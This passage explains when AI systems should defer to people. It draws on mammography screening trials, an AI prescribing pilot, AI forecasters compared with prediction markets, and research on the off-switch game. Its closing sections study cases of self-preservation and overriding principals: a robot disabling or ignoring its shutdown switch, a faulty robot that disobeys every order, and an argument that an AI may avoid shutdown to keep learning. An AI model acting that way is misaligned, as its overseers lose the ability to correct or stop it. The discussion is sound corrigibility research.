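The same early data show how little radiologists found in the scans with low scores.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

An accuracy threshold is little help in deciding whether a radiologist should read the low-score scans in the first row, because cancer is so rare at screening that a system that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. As with a coding agent's permission requests, a reading is worthwhile if the loss it prevents outweighs the time it takes. At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist spends about 100 hours on low-score scans for each cancer found, so these readings are worthwhile if finding that cancer is worth more than those hours.

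Screening programmes already make this kind of trade. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. On average, a first reading of a low-score scan finds less than half as many cancers as an ordinary second reading adds. This comparison probably makes the AI look slightly better than it is, because it counts only the six cancers that radiologists found, and they may have looked less carefully when the screen showed a low score.

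When an AI score determines which mammograms go unread, a higher cut-off saves more work but misses more cancers. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, which tested an AI system on 2,652 past examinations, estimated that leaving those with scores of 5 or below unread would save 47% of the work and miss 7% of the cancers. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would miss only 1% of the cancers but save 17% of the work.

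The Spanish AITIC trial tested such a cut-off in practice. It compared two strategies on the scans of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024 (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). In one, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, the AI classified low-risk scans as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

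| | Double reading | Low-risk scans left to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 | 55 |
| Change in radiologists' workload | – | −63.6% |

For every 1,000 women screened, the AI strategy found one more cancer and led to seven more recalls. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with only 83 more recalls. The extra recalls in Spain must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, because the scans that the AI classified as normal went unread and led to no recalls. This suggests that the remaining human readers were the part of the system that needed adjusting. Detection and recalls both rose with conventional mammograms, but neither changed much with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

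Detection rates don't measure how many cancers both strategies missed, so interval cancers will matter here too. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AITIC researchers want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme stops having radiologists read low-risk scans. The Norwegian researchers understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, but they think a suitable definition of oversight could allow AI alone to read low-risk scans.

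*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist. Its search ended before the AITIC results and MASAI's interval cancer results came out. The review also found that the accuracy of AI systems varied so much between studies that a programme cannot assume it will get another programme's results, and should test the system on its own scans first. This finding applies to both AITIC and MASAI, which used the same AI product.

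### When showing the forecast makes decisions worse

Many hospitals use AI more simply, by showing clinicians its estimate and leaving the decision to them. As with the monsoon forecasts, this should not hurt anyone who combines the estimate correctly with what they already know. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by having professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their judgments, but the AI's probabilities did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The probabilities improved judgments when they were close to 0% or 100% and worsened them when they were in between.

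Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent when both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to raise the probability to 40%. The AI also gives 40%, because of the same shadow. The probability should stay at 40%, since the AI has added no new evidence. Counting the shadow once multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by six, which gives 40%. A radiologist who counts it twice multiplies them by 36, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

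Underweighting the AI's evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI has noticed something new that should raise the probability from 10% to 80%, which means multiplying the odds by 36. A radiologist who gives this evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only six and stops at 40%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, doesn't fix both mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

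Suppose the clinician in the first table sees the AI's answer to every yes-or-no question, can't tell which cases are hard, and accepts the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. Accuracy is then halfway between the clinician's and the AI's, at 94% for routine cases and 84% for hard ones.

| Who decides | Right overall |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% |
| Clinician who sees the AI's answer | 91.5% |
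| Clinician alone | 93% |
| Clinician for routine cases, AI for hard ones | 96% |

A broader set of experiments supports this. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better at a task are presumably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. Combinations did worse in tasks that involved making decisions, and significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved since then, so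 the AI is probably the better judge more often now, which is when combinations tended to do worse.

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's scores and did better than radiologists who had no AI. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, which also found a gain in that comparison. MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone. The trial's design may have helped. The radiologists looked at each scan before turning on the AI's marks, and Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make them more willing to recall women on the high-risk list and less willing to recall those on the low-risk list. Practice may have helped too, since the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from seeing how recalled cases turned out.

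*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. A panel of senior readers then reviewed only the cases where these readers had decided against recall but the AI had recommended it, with the suspicious areas marked. The first decision was therefore independent of the AI, and the panel spent no time on cases where the two agreed.

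### Utah's prescribing pilot

Where nobody yet knows how often an AI is wrong, a regulator can let it act alone gradually. In October 2026, Utah approved an AI that issues new prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review. The company behind it, Nolla Health, offers it to adults through an app. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the three stages:

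- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. A wrong cream is usually easy to stop, so L is small and a review the next day still prevents most of the harm. Neither would be true of a drug that can do serious damage with the first dose.

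Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)^100, which is about 5% when e is 3%. A perfect record is therefore good evidence against an error rate much above 3%, but it cannot rule out 2%. In general, after n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be about |
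|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how serious the error is. It probably is if the error is prescribing a cream that doesn't work. But if one prescription in 10,000 caused a severe reaction, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. The pilot's first two stages can reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones, so the short list of permitted treatments has to protect patients from those that are rare and serious.

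The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only half, a perfect record over 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if they saw the recommendation before forming their own view, as the physician does in the first stage. In a stricter test, the physician would choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

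Other Utah pilots set different limits. One, run by Legion, only renews existing prescriptions. Its first audit stage covers 250 requests, which would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.2% if no errors were found. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. This is a crude form of deferring case by case, with the categories fixed in advance because learning from mistakes in them would do too much harm.

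State approval may not settle whether these systems are legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs federal review.

The weekly samples in the third stage have to catch any later decline in accuracy, for example after a software update or when a different group of patients starts using the app. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 50, and the error rate suddenly rises to 2%. The sample has a 64% chance of including at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance by the end of the second. By then about 40 patients will have received a wrong prescription.

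## When an AI forecaster should trust itself over the market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a crowd forecast of 50%. An AI that disagrees with the price can bet on its own forecast, adopt the price, or combine the two. Adopting the price is a form of deferring that costs far less than a physician's review.

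Crowd forecasts are usually worth considering. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarises research on about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

### How much to bet

Suppose an AI gives an event a 60% chance and the contract costs 50 cents. If the AI is right, each contract earns 10 cents on average. Staking everything on every such bet would give the highest average winnings, but the first loss would wipe the bettor out. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, instead maximises the long-run growth of the bettor's funds. If p is the bettor's probability and m is the price, and p is higher than m, the share of funds to stake is

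(p − m) / (1 − m).

Here the stake is 0.10/0.50, or 20% of the bettor's funds. At a price of 50 cents, a winning bet doubles the stake, so a win multiplies the funds by 1.2 and a loss multiplies them by 0.8. If the true chance of winning is 60%, the funds grow by about 2% per bet in the long run. If it is 50%, they shrink by about 2% per bet, because a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $120 and then $96. After 50 wins and 50 losses, about $13 of the original $100 is left.

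| True chance | Growth per bet, staking 20% | Growth per bet, staking 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| 55% | About 0 | +0.4% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.1% |

An AI that bets the full Kelly stake, the amount that maximizes long-run growth if its forecast is right, gains nothing if the true probability is halfway between its forecast and the market price. Betting a quarter of that stake gives up more than half of the growth when the forecast is right, but avoids nearly all of the loss when the market price is right instead. Raven-Agent, an automated trader described in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), bets a quarter for this reason.

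### Why a disagreement is evidence

If an AI gives a 60% chance to each of 200 events and 120 of them happen, it is perfectly calibrated on those events. But as with the monsoon forecasts, calibration alone is not enough when the user has other information, which here is the market price.

| Market price | AI's forecast | Events | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 100 | 50 |
| 70% | 60% | 100 | 70 |

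The AI would bet on the first hundred events and against the second hundred. Only the traders could tell the two groups apart, so the AI's average profit would be zero in both, and with Kelly stakes its funds would shrink.

When an AI disagrees with the market, sometimes it has found something the traders missed, and sometimes it has made a mistake. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance to each of five contracts that cost 50 cents, and it is right about one while the market is right about the other four. The average true chance is then 52%, and the Kelly stake falls from 20% of the bankroll to 4%.

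Wang and colleagues' trading records show that an AI can forecast badly on the questions where it disagrees with the market. They replayed 58 trades on the exchange Polymarket, all on contracts priced below their AI's forecast. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Betting $10 on each contract lost 10.7% of the money staked. Betting more when the gap between forecast and price was wider lost 55.5%, because some of the widest gaps came from the AI's worst forecasts. The full Raven-Agent method, which drops doubtful trades and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, gained 15.9% on 42 trades, too few to show that it would keep making money.

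A simple way to allow for what the traders know is a weighted average:

combined forecast = w × AI's forecast + (1 − w) × price.

If the AI's forecast gets a weight of one third, a forecast of 60% and a market price of 50% combine to about 53%, and the Kelly stake is just under 7% of the bankroll. The right weight depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the market.

### AI forecasters against people

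Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. In autumn 2025, they still outperformed every model on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. Its overall accuracy was not significantly different from theirs (p = 0.41).

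Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty when comparing them with the human forecasters. It agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

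The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored 20 points per question below the professionals. Across 99 questions in spring 2026, Metaculus estimated the gap at 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points by summer, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

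AI systems passed ordinary forecasters earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower is better. The median forecast of the general public scored 0.145, that of superforecasters 0.111, and a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater 0.108. The strongest systems combine a general model with software for research and forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ChatGPT and Claude without such software are only about six months behind.

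### AI forecasters against prices

Market prices are harder to beat. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. GPT-5, the most accurate model, was as accurate as the market price and better calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the price. Yet betting on its forecasts returned only 94 cents per dollar. The betting rule required a dollar bet on every contract, even when the model's forecast was close to the price.

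Some models were more accurate than the market price well before an event, but less accurate in the last hours, when traders reacted faster to news. An AI therefore has more reason to trust its own forecast a month ahead than on the day.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the newest large comparison, uses ForecastBench to examine 527 AI and human entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. The market price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them. No entry was significantly more accurate than the price after a correction for the number of tests.

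ForecastBench shows entrants a market price but scores them against the price ten days later, so the comparison is harsher than it looks. On 3,175 questions, the price's Brier score improved from 0.084 to 0.077 over those ten days. Cassi's best entry beat the later price by 0.022, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Both leads are significant if each is tested alone. Dominus argues that testing each alone is fair because other people had already singled out both entries. This argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score, probably on many of the same questions.

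The table gives Brier scores for AI forecasts and for market prices from the same time. Each row covers different questions, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Forecaster | Questions | Forecaster's score | Price's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 57 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Bridgewater's AI, spring 2025 | 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Bridgewater's AI, live, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
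| GPT-5, to October 2025 | 1,367 events | 0.184 | 0.187 |

Weaker models should copy the market price. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the price, and scored them on an index where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9.

### What an AI adds to the price

Averaging an AI's forecast with the market price can be more accurate than using the price alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the market. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets in politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, and forecast each at five dates. The AI scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111, where lower is better. The best weighted average, with about one third of the weight on the AI and two thirds on the price, scored 0.106. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's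 weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, so the AI very probably added something, although five forecasts of the same market provide less evidence than forecasts of five separate markets would.

Simple algebra explains how the worse forecaster helps. Write D for the average squared gap between the AI's forecast and the price. For any weight w on the AI,

combined score = w × AI's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × D.

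The first two terms average the two scores. The last term is the benefit of combining, because when the AI and the price err in different directions, their errors partly cancel. The weight that gives the lowest combined score is

w = 1/2 − (AI's score − price's score) / 2D.

The published scores imply that D was about 0.044, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points. The AI's score was worse by 0.015, so the formula gives a weight of 0.5 − 0.015/0.088, or about 0.33, which is consistent with the weight that Alur and colleagues found.

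Under the same formula, an AI should ignore the market price only if its own score is better than the price's by at least D. If Cassi's forecasts differed from prices as much as Bridgewater's did, its lead of 0.022 would justify giving its forecasts a weight of 75%. An AI whose score equals the price's should get half the weight, provided that its forecasts differ from the price.

On 76 other market questions, averaging the forecasts of Bridgewater's AI with the market price worsened its score from 0.075 to 0.079 (lower is better). But the 0.075 appears to come from a version that had already been given the price, since the AI scored 0.085 without it. Averaging would then have counted the price twice. An AI should forecast without access to the price if its forecast will later be averaged with that price.

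*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining the model's forecast with the market price improved predictions, but it covered only contracts on whether a company will mention a particular word in an earnings call. The large 2026 comparisons measure AI systems against prices and do not test an average of the two. Since the systems have become more accurate, the best weight on the AI has probably risen above one third.

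### Leaked answers

In many tests, an AI "forecasts" events that have already happened, using only information from before a cut-off date. Search engines make the cut-off hard to enforce. Alur and colleagues searched for a company's shares with a cut-off of July 2024 and got back a page whose live price display showed the price from July 2025.

An estimated 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the cut-off. Removing every forecast that an automated checker flagged changed the AI's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Leaks made much more difference to another model, OpenAI's OSS-120b. It appeared to beat the market with a score of 0.108 on the 1,610 questions, but about 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

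A live test rules out such leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. In its live test, Bridgewater's AI did slightly better than the market price, but 64 markets are too few to show which forecasts better. An AI that cannot look up the news should defer to the market. Without search, Bridgewater's AI had a Brier score of 0.361 in the same test, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models that use only their training data with the market price on the date that data ends. Over 208 questions, the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the price's.

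### Trading costs and thin markets

A better forecast may still lose money, because the price to buy a contract is higher than the price to sell it. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts this gap at 2 to 5 cents in many markets. If traders can buy a contract at 52 cents and sell it at 48, a bettor using the combined forecast of 53.3% expects a profit of 1.3 cents, compared with 3.3 cents at the 50-cent midpoint. The Kelly stake falls from just under 7% to just under 3%. A 2-cent fee would turn the expected profit into a loss. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecaster can improve on a busy, well-calibrated market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03, so there is little profit to cover these costs.

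Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi between January and March 2026. The models made 2,916 trades in total and all lost money, from 16% for GLM-4.7 to 31% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks on Polymarket, where they could choose any market on the exchange. They also traded much less there, and one didn't trade at all, so the smaller loss may be due as much to trading less as to skill. Better models have since been released, but they would still face trading costs.

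Simulated trading makes results look better because every order goes through, whereas on Kalshi the models often had nobody to trade with at their chosen price. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays old markets with fees and realistic order books, and finds that frequent trading without regard to costs can do badly.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company told him its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is arithmetically possible, since a system with a steady ten-point advantage at a price of 50 cents would get there in about 540 bets at full Kelly stakes. But founders who lost their money have less reason to talk about it, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried.

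The method also gets harder to use as the bettor's funds grow. A 20% stake is $7 at the start and $200,000 once the bettor has $1 million, and in a thin market an order that large would push the price up long before the bettor had bought enough. An AI is most likely to forecast better than the market price in thin markets, because few traders have corrected the price, but it can also make the least money there.

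Costs of this kind don't arise when an AI uses a market price to make some other decision. Suppose a travel agent's AI can pay $30 to make a ticket refundable, which would save $100 if the airline's staff go on strike, so the action threshold is a 30% chance of a strike. The AI puts the chance at 20% and the market puts it at 40%. If the AI gives its own forecast a weight of one third, the combined forecast is 33%, so it should pay, although it would not have done so on its own forecast. If the market had put the chance at 25%, the AI could have skipped the averaging, because any weighted average of 20% and 25% is below 30%.

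### When many AIs make the same mistake

When an AI forecaster disagrees with the market, agreement from other AIs may add little support, because they may share training data, sources and habits of reasoning. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports forecasts for all 104 matches by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. The four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, and all four lost money when they bet against it. Agreement on the favourite doesn't prove that the models share errors, since any sensible forecaster will often pick the stronger team. But the losses suggest that when a model disagreed with the market, agreement from the other three was little protection against being wrong.

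Suppose each AI's forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points. If r is the correlation between any two AIs' errors, the typical error of an average of n AIs is

10 × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

| AIs in the average | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 points | 9.2 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 9.0 points |

When AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a hundred forecasts is hardly better than averaging four. The same limit applies to repeated runs of one model, because averaging removes some of the random variation between runs but none of the mistakes that every run makes. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. At Metaculus, adding more bots eventually made the forecast worse. In summer 2026, the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals,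 and an average of all 274 scored 12 points below, probably because the larger group included many weak bots.

An AI gains more from a source whose mistakes differ from its own, even if that source is somewhat less accurate. The market price is often such a source today, but it may become less useful as AI systems do more of the trading. If most traders in a market rely on the same model, the price will contain that model's errors, and a copy of the model will produce a forecast close to the price even when both are wrong.

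## Whether an AI unsure of what people want should let them decide

In most of the earlier cases, from orchards to prediction markets, someone could put a figure on the loss from a mistake. But an AI assistant may predict exactly what an action will do and still not know whether the person it works for would want the result.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether an AI unsure of what people want would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. They proposed making the machine unsure of its goal, so that a person reaching for the switch gives it evidence that it has the goal wrong.

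### The game and its proof

A robot is considering one action. Write U for the action's value to the person, which is negative if the person would rather it didn't happen. The person knows U and the robot has only probabilities for it, but the robot wants whatever is best for the person. It has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the person a say. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
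- Propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead, for a result worth U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Suppose for now that the person never makes a mistake and that waiting costs nothing. The person then allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting always produces the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Without the person, the robot can only compare the average value of acting, E[U], with 0 and take the larger. Waiting is at least as good:

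E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This holds because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. Its average is therefore at least as large as the average of U or 0, whichever is larger.

Waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over acting is the average loss the person prevents, and its advantage over switching off is the average gain the person allows. This is the value of asking from the warehouse example, except that the uncertainty is about the person's wishes instead of the river.

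Suppose U, the action's value to the person, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person stops the action in the bad cases. So the robot should ask, even though it is fairly sure the person will like the action.

Now let the person choose wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

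0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1, the value of acting, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. At 50%, the person's choice is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that somebody presses at random to a lightning strike, because either would turn the robot off without giving it any information about U.

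They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person blocks the good action 12% of the time but allows the bad one only 2% of the time, deferring is still worth about 6.

### When the robot is nearly sure

A 46% error rate allows for many human mistakes, but the tolerable rate falls as the robot becomes more confident. The table uses the same gain of 10 and loss of 20.

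| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what a person wants learns nothing by asking, so any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason not to ask. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

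Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds the same weakness in an ordinary case. An assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel thinks the booking's value to its owner is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. People mishear questions, change their minds and deceive themselves about what they want, so their answers could easily mislead more often than that.

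Neth also distinguishes listening from obeying. A robot that hears the person's answer and then makes its own choice never expects to lose by listening, but it may ignore the answer. Take the robot in the third row, which is 99% sure, and a person who errs 5% of the time. After the person says no, the chance that the action is good is still 0.0495/0.059, or 84%, and going ahead is worth about 5 on average. If the robot's 99% is calibrated, most of this person's refusals are mistakes, but if it isn't, the robot overrules people who could have corrected it.

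Designers could make robots less confident, but this can also make them less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot did the most for its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more inclined to wait and less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, if people are imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

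### When obedience costs value

If people err, a robot that always obeys will repeat their errors. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared an obedient robot with one that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and then does what it thinks the person would like best. If the second robot has the right model of the person, it does at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the person's orders are always perfect. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, because a robot that follows every order can do no better than the orders.

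Suppose the owner of a travel assistant has always paid extra to avoid early flights, then orders a 6 a.m. flight that saves $5. The order may be a mistake, in which case the assistant might help by booking the 10 a.m. flight instead. But the owner may have a funeral to attend at noon. If the assistant's model of the owner contains only prices and departure times, the assistant cannot consider that explanation and will treat a sensible order as a mistake.

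In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than obedient robots. When the models instead included irrelevant things, the robots obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the obedient ones. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too much in the robot's model rather than too little.

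They also suggest a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, this helped the robots with incomplete models and didn't harm the others. They advise aiming for robots that can judge when to follow an order, but erring towards obedience until the models are better.

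### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that a robot can be trusted to notice such faults. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In one example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and tells the robot which action to take. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates the −50 as +54.

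The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even a shutdown, because it decides for itself whether to comply and predicts that shutting down would forgo a gain. In 5% of games the person loses 50, which lowers their average result by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so they would be better off without any robot.

If engineers instead wire the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This fails if the faulty robot can find a way around the switch. Carey therefore wants a shutdown mechanism small enough for engineers to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it and that still stops when its beliefs about human values are wrong.

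The off-switch theorem is correct, but it covers only robots whose probabilities make sense, and a shutdown switch matters most when they don't. Milli and colleagues' ten-order test has the same limit. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both under one name. It would predict every order perfectly, pass the test, and keep taking the worse action.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the robot four goals separate from its task: deferring, keeping the switch within reach, telling the truth and limiting side effects. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown.) Nayebi sets the weights so that no reward for the task can make up for a failure to defer. The robot doesn't need to be unsure of U to leave its switch alone. But somebody still has to write these goals correctly, and a sign error in them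 would do as much damage as the one in Carey's example.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side only part of the information. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it can see whether the deletion code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

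| Value of running the code | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

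The best policy is for the assistant to run older code without asking and to ask only about newer code. The person then knows that any question concerns newer code, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though the person makes no mistakes and wants the same thing as the assistant.

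The assistant could also say which code it has. If it did so and always deferred, the person could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can tell the person everything it has seen can always defer without loss. But in some of their examples, giving the person some more information, or letting the assistant send a slightly longer message, makes it best for the assistant to defer less often.

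The monsoon forecasters had the opposite problem, because farmers knew things about the stakes that the forecasters didn't. In both cases, the better remedy is to give the information to whoever decides. This is hard when an AI's reasons are too long or technical for a person to check.

### When the robot has finished learning

An AI that defers in order to learn may stop deferring when it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown even before then if it expects to understand human values better later, because it could keep studying people and then act on what it learns. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it averages over its remaining doubts and behaves like a machine with a fixed goal.

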